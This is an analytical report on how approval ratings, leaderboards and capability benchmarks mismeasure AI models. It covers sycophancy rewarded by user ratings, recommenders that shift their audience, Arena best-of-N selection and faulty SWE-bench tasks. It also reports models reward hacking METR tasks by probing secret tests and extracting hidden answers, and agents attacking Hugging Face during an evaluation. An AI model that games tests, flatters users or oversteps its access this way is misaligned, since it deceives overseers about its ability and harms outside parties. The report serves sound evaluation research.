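The bad answers did not necessarily cause the high ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who seek agreement may also rate generously. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so differences in subject matter probably do not explain it.

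They also tested a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Developers use such models as a reward, and this one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite Claude to take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often Claude took over. A more carefully built signal may therefore avoid the worst effects of raw ratings, but this one did not discourage the behaviour.

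### Changing the audience

A system can also score higher if its users change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a news recommender whose developer rewards it for predicting what readers will click on. Suppose it has 500 readers with narrow interests, whose clicks it predicts 90% of the time, and 500 with broad interests, whose clicks it predicts 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 75%. If half of the broad readers get bored and leave, accuracy rises to 80%, just as a college's graduation rate rises when it refuses weak applicants. If everyone stays but 200 of the broad readers develop narrow interests, accuracy rises to 81%. In neither case has the recommender become better at predicting a given kind of reader.

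Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. Their main point is that the training method can determine whether a system learns to exploit such changes, even if the measure stays the same.

They demonstrate this with a simple game in which a learner chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting adds half a point to the current round but takes a full point off the next. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating represents behavior that a recommender's developer does not want, which is giving up some accuracy today to make the audience easier to predict tomorrow.

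Ordinary training that rewarded only the current round almost always taught the learner to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Cooperators tend to have higher scores when the learners are compared, so they get copied. With large populations, learners often ended up cooperating even though the reward for each round had not changed. This method selects among the parties being rewarded, as a state does when it closes its lowest-scoring colleges.

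Avoiding population-based training does not fully solve the problem. A learner trained with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs, even though the training involved no copying.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service less if they disliked its recommendations. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it changed readers' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. The audience usually ended up with one type of reader. The researchers chose how recommendations would affect readers in the simulation, so it cannot show how much real recommenders change people.

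One possible remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of its environment, so that any change a learner made benefited another learner instead. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Williams and colleagues cite later studies of recommenders, by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), that also found incentives to influence users in order to get better feedback. Among rated conversations with the chatbot Claude, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the records do not show why. Risky topics such as relationships became more common, but the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot explain the whole increase.

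Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different people were leaving ratings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ratings come from risky conversations and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the share of ratings from risky conversations rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though their number is still 50. A company that trains on the new ratings will then unintentionally give more weight to the preferences of users in those conversations.

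### When approval tracks benefit

One defense of user ratings is that the alternatives are proxies too. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not want what users want. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, hearts and helpfulness generally rose and fell together, although putting more weight on hearts made the chatbot less helpful. New users whose share of replies given hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week.

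This last result is weak evidence of benefit. People who like a product from the start are more likely both to leave hearts and to return, and people also return to things they depend on. The work on Meta's characters is somewhat stronger evidence. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, and the rate at which the model followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the project. Users presumably want characters to stay in character. But Meta also had annotators check for this directly, so the improvement may not have come from pursuing engagement.

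Approval is probably a good guide when users can quickly see whether an answer worked, as with a recipe or a small piece of code, but a worse one when the harm comes later or stays hidden, as with the failed bookings.

A company could test whether approval tracks benefit by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model, one trained with user ratings and one without. It would then compare the versions on something other than approval, such as whether a booking exists, or whether people asked a month later would follow the same advice again. If the version trained on ratings also did better on these measures, that would be good evidence that approval tracks benefit.

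The average could still hide harm to a minority. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, 2% of whom are susceptible, and one version raises the share of susceptible users who regret a decision by ten percentage points. The overall rate of regret would rise by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, but the ten-point difference among the 2,000 susceptible users in each group would be clear. The company would therefore have to identify these users before the trial began. It would also have to keep following people who stopped using the chatbot, because otherwise a version that drove away its unhappiest users would look better than it was.

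## AI leaderboards: choosing which model version to publish

Companies also use people's approval to rank chatbots. The public website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, has done this since 2023. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models labelled A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The website chooses which two models to compare. Because the vote is blind, a company's fame doesn't earn it votes.

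A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The Arena converts these strengths into points on a scale similar to chess ratings. Excluding ties, a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

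A high rank brings publicity and can influence investors. In the blog post *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, software developer Willison (2025) estimates that investors were using the leaderboard's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

A developer about to release a model usually has several candidate versions, each slightly better at different tasks. If the developer can test them all privately on the Arena and publish only one, it chooses which version's score appears on the leaderboard.

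### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because a different set of voters would have voted differently. For a version chosen in advance, the error averages zero. For the version with the highest score it does not, because a high score is partly a sign of good luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

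expected best score − true score = m(N) · σ

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2 for 27.

σ depends on the number of votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the gain from publishing the best of 27 versions by repeatedly resampling 4,676 Arena votes. With a median of 163 votes per model, the gain was 45 points. Messing projects that the gain would fall to 10 points with 3,464 votes, the median for a newly listed model. These figures imply that σ is about 22 points in the first case and 5 in the second. With 1,000 votes, the fewest the Arena now accepts, σ would be about 9 points.

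| Equal versions tested | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with about 3,500 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 11 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, and collecting more votes reduces it.

### Telling luck from a better version

Versions usually differ in quality, and testing them to find the best one is legitimate. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the best measured score exceeds the average version's true score by about m(N) · √(τ² + σ²). On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead comes from a higher true score, and the rest is luck. With 27 versions, τ = 10 and σ = 5, the lead is 22.4 points, of which 17.9 come from a higher true score and 4.5 from luck.

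To separate luck from quality, the Arena could collect new votes on the winning version and calculate its score from those votes alone. In this example, the score should fall by 4.5 points on average, or by the full 10 if all 27 versions were equally good. The new score also has random error, so a single result is weak evidence, but the average fall over many releases would show how much luck had raised the winning scores.

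The new votes have to replace the old ones. If the Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones and calculates a single score from all 5,000, about three fifths of the luck in the old score remains.

Even a perfect fresh test shows only that Arena voters prefer the version. A version tuned to those voters' taste will pass the test, because they really do prefer it.

### The Llama 4 version that users could not get

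In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranking confused users, who did not find the model that good. The version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the one Meta had released.

Willison quotes the Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the votes, promised to rank the released version as well, and changed their rules.

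The problem was that voters judged an experimental version of the model, while users could download a different one. Voters may well have preferred the experimental version, and another 10,000 votes might have confirmed its rank, but users would still have learned little about the version available to them.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long audit of the Arena. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say that the company's experience there prompted the study. The others work at five universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The audit combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

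The Arena's public data leave out private tests. To find them, the team collected 5,800 battles (comparisons of two answers) from the website between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their makers. If a model's answers consistently named the same company, the team attributed the model to that company. By this method, it counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It counted another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images.

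Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are approximate. But the Arena has confirmed that it helped Meta test models before the Llama 4 release, and it did not dispute the number in its reply to the study. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what the 27 versions scored, so Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much testing several versions could raise a score. Their paper's results are inconsistent. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the results depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes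 each, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrive.

The operators have the stronger argument about luck. Their estimate of 11 points is close to Messing's later one. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a spread of about 27 points in the measured scores, far more than voting error produces with 3,000 votes, so most of such a gain would come from real differences between the versions.

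The experimental Maverick shows that a version can be better at winning Arena votes without being better for other purposes. A larger boost therefore need not reflect a substantially better model, although the operators concluded that it must, and that a good benchmark should help developers find that model.

### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the Arena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

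Arena replied that the copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by chance. It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, which their paper now includes. The intervals are roughly ±20 points, which means a standard error of about 10 for each copy and 15 for the difference, so a gap of 17 is consistent with chance.

That is correct, but it doesn't answer the study's point, because publishing the best of several versions takes advantage of this kind of chance variation. If both copies have a true score of about 1060, publishing only the higher score overstates the model's score by about 9 points. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is roughly twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters like them.

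The two sides also disagreed about who could run such tests. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. By its count, which includes image models, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Both accounts could be accurate if testing was open to everyone but small labs did not know about it or had few versions to test.

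In an earlier reply, the operators stressed, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison found this disappointing because a developer can still test several versions and release the one that scored highest. He wanted a footnote on each top model giving the number of versions tested and all their scores.

### Votes and prompts as training data

Each battle also gives the developer a real user's prompt and possibly a verdict on the answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena had objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. Arena's own count for open models was 40.9%, close to the paper's current combined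 total of 38.6% for the two groups.

The differences arise partly because Arena shows some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

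More votes make a model's score more accurate, which reduces the gain from luck. Access to prompts gives a lasting advantage. A company that runs its own model can record every prompt the Arena sends to it, and testing more versions brings in more prompts. 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was better than one from Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

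| Arena data in the mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence about the Arena itself. Singh's team chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's.

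That correlation shows that the test ranks models in general much as voters do, but by Goodhart's law this may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompt. The flat MMLU scores show that the training did not improve general knowledge, though the model may still have become better at conversation. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model on Arena-like prompts, but it cannot show how many Arena points that training adds.

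### Models that stop receiving votes

The Arena also changes which models are counted by no longer showing some of them to voters. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included most models of every kind, but a somewhat larger share of the open ones: 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the open-weight models and 89% of the open-source models.

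A retired model's score is based on old prompts, and the mix of prompts changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Suppose a model beats a typical rival on 40% of English prompts and 60% of the others. It would win about 45% of votes on the earlier mix and 49% on the later one, which would raise its score by about 27 points. If the Arena retired the model in 2023, its score would not include this increase.

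In simulations with invented models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model while the prompts changed could change the ranking of the remaining models, because their scores partly depend on their battles with it. The simulations did not measure how much this has affected the real leaderboard.

### The rules in late 2026

The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April. The table compares them with what Singh and colleagues recommended.

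| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the results of private tests privately and may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no limit except the Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
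| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances, but more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

The Arena began publishing its list of retired models in June 2025, according to the version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* in force that summer. In that policy, LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard. In its 2026 rules, it promises to release only "a fraction" of the platform's data, although it says anyone can use the released data to audit the ranking.

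The Arena's rules now directly address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before releasing a model publicly must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. If the released version differs, the Arena removes the model until it has been retested.

The Arena's main response to best-of-N selection is to label the affected scores. In its 2025 reply, it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. That September it introduced a broader rule, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The Arena marks such a model's score as "preliminary" until "enough" new votes have arrived.

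This warns readers when luck is most likely to matter, but the rules do not specify how many votes are enough or whether old votes still count. The Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

If the final score came only from new votes, readers would no longer need to know how many private versions a developer tested to correct the score for luck. They might still want to know, because a developer that tested 27 versions has had more chances to fit its model to Arena voters than one that tested a single version. The rules do not require anyone to publish the number.

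Scores can also change because the Arena changes which votes count. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. These chats involve longer and harder prompts, so a model's score can change even if the model has not. The operators found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The operators now adjust the scores for both biases.

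### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Private selection matters most when a lead is large enough to look convincing but small enough to be luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined how common such leads are on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate ranking based on fixed test questions. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they compared from different developers, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance even if the developer had tested only one version.

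The first-placed model was one of the three exceptions, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. Under one of Yang and Chen's assumptions about how similar the versions were, this lead would still be convincing if the developer had chosen from up to 17 versions, but not from 20. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead would still be convincing if its developer had chosen from 27. The number of versions these developers tested is unknown, so the calculation shows only how many each could have chosen from with its lead still convincing.

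Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so luck raises the top score less than it would among independent versions. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity should reduce the correction less on the Arena, where different voters judge each version on different prompts.

Using a single AI judge instead of human voters would make the problem worse. Messing projects that with 3,464 votes per model, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain 41 points under one judge with one set of instructions, compared with 10 under human voters. More comparisons would not remove the effect of a judge's particular tastes, but averaging over three judges and five wordings of the instructions would reduce the gain to 7 points.

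Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many versions they considered and how they fixed the list before seeing any results. But a developer could understate the number, and the operators would have difficulty checking it. They also suggest testing the winner on new data, which works even if the operators don't know the number.

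## AI capability scores: how rule-breaking successes and faulty tasks are counted

Even a single version of a model can receive very different scores, depending on how the tester counts faulty tasks and tasks the model passed by breaking the rules. Both problems affect the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

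METR doesn't pay anyone for a high score, but *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for longer time horizons and that investors study the results closely. METR accepts free computing credits from the large AI companies, but not money.

### Reading a horizon off a curve

METR hires experienced professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If two people finish a task in four and nine hours, its length is six hours. A third person who gave up after twelve hours would not count, so the human times are also subject to a selection effect.

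The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Actual results are lumpier. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

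Finding where the curve crosses 50% requires long tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

Equal ratios on the scale also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

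### Ten runs, three success rates

Suppose a model makes ten runs on eight-hour tasks. Three succeed within the rules, four succeed by breaking them and three fail. The table shows the success rate under three ways of counting the rule-breaking runs, and the horizon each rate would give if the curve passed exactly through it at eight hours.

| The four rule-breaking runs | Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
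|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% (3 of 10) | 3.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% (7 of 10) | 18.7 hours | 43.6 hours |
| Dropped | 50% (3 of 6) | 8 hours | 8 hours |

METR fits its curve to all the tasks at once, so four runs would not move a real estimate as far as in this example. But a horizon can still be much more sensitive than a success rate, because a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way when the curve is flat.

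### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was not yet on general release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from this model than from any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. (A model can learn such reward hacking from training against faulty graders, but the evaluation did not establish where this model learned it.)

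| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The last range extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If a model cheats in all six runs of a task, dropping them removes the task, and the long tasks show where the curve crosses 50%.

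METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended heavily on which cheats it detected and how it treated them. It added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the task lengths that the suite can measure.

METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's results on other tests and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks. That judgment best fits the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But some of this evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing and which had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the company's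 review changed none of its conclusions.

How gamed runs are counted may have mattered less for earlier models. According to *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated article by Smith, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours when gamed runs counted as failures and 13 hours when they counted as successes. The two estimates differ by a factor of a little over 2, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

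### The case for each way of counting

Counting cheats as failures measures how often a model does the work it was asked to do. It also keeps new figures comparable with METR's earlier ones and means that a developer gains nothing from a model that cheats openly. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule can understate ability, which is more dangerous than overstating it when judging whether a model is safe to release. The rule also depends on detection, since any cheat that METR misses counts as a success. METR looks for suspicious runs with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review what turns up.

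The main argument for counting cheats as successes is that finding a hole in a test environment takes real skill, and a person who wanted to misuse the model wouldn't care about the rules. Some tasks may also state their rules badly. But if cheats count, human working time no longer measures difficulty, because copying the expected answer out of a hidden file is about as easy for a 20-hour task as for a one-hour task. A horizon based on such successes therefore means very little.

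Dropping the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them honestly as it did on the rest. GAO made the same assumption about borrowers in long forbearance when it recalculated default rates. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, so the 50% in the example is too high.

A tester with enough time can avoid having to decide how to count rule-breaking successes by closing the loophole and running the tasks again. According to Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor did this with Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

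If the 63% applies to the whole original score, counting the lookups as failures would give a score of about 32%, and excluding those attempts would give 71%, close to the 73% from the new runs. So the model could apparently solve most of the tasks it had looked up, and treating every lookup as a failure would have badly understated its ability. This is one model on one test, though, and it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

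The choice of rule also affects some models far more than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios were built to study reward hacking, so the rates may be quite different on ordinary tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

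### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

A tester can also score honest work incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, has 500 tasks from open-source Python software. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these tasks. OpenAI chose them because o3, one of its older models, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described; one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

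The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited. Picking tasks this way helps find tests that reject correct answers, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones, since a model would usually pass those.

OpenAI did not publish scores for the sound tasks alone, so this example uses a hypothetical model. Suppose it passes 400 of the 500 tasks (80%), including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Without the faulty tasks, it passes 369 of 418, or 88.3%. A college that refuses weak applicants improves its results by the same arithmetic, although here there is a good reason for the removal. If someone repaired the 82 tasks instead and the model passed 74 of them, its score would be 443 of 500, or 88.6%.

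Removing the faulty tasks can also change which model ranks first. Another model that passes 390 tasks, none of them faulty, trails with 78% on the full set but leads with 93.3% on the sound tasks.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Faulty tasks therefore favour models that saw the answers in training.

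OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, including the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

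The best-scoring model had passed 587 of these 731 tasks (80.3%). By the engineers' count, only 482 of the tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Without the broken tasks, its score could be anywhere from 70% (if it had passed all 249 of them) to 100% (if it had passed only 105).

Some of the 105 will be tasks with lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the answer or looked it up, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark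 because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

METR has also revised its own suite, adding long tasks and removing flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave new estimates for 14 models, mostly within the old ranges, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated pace of progress became much faster. Modest changes to individual scores can increase the estimated pace if they raise newer models' scores more than older models' scores.

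### A developer that audits its own exam

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in what its audits find. A developer benefits if a benchmark on which its models do badly loses credibility, or if auditors look harder for tests that reject correct answers than for tests that accept wrong ones. Starting from the failures of one of its own models, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, makes auditors more likely to find tests that reject correct answers, even if nobody intends it. The developer also decides when to audit and what to publish.

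There are still good reasons to believe these audits. OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, included evidence that its own model had seen the answers, and withdrew advice it had given only months before. Its second audit also looked for lenient tests, and fixing those would lower scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent check of the whole public set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Excluding lenient tests, which don't make a task unsolvable, OpenAI's two counts come to roughly 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

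An outside group with no model to sell would still be a better auditor. It could review a random sample of all the tasks, passed and failed, and publish every model's score before and after the corrections.

### The software around the model

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions and that people can all solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores with two harnesses. The "Standard" harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

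| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both of the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are genuine and were counted under the same rule. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A customer who can use those features may care more about the higher score.

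Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake.

Other models have also scored higher with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, before Astra's release. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the team's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The team is promoting that harness, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

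### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

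The new suite has longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Earlier versions of the suite relied on tasks that a program could grade, which is also a form of selection. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this favours tidy tasks and makes AI look more capable than it is at real work. His main evidence comes from the company's own figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.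 On that work, the 50% horizon would be no more than a few hours.

The two sets of hours are not quite comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably assume staff who know the code and would finish sooner. But this would explain the whole gap between a few hours and a working week only if newcomers took around ten times as long as insiders. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, so Naam is probably right about at least part of the gap.

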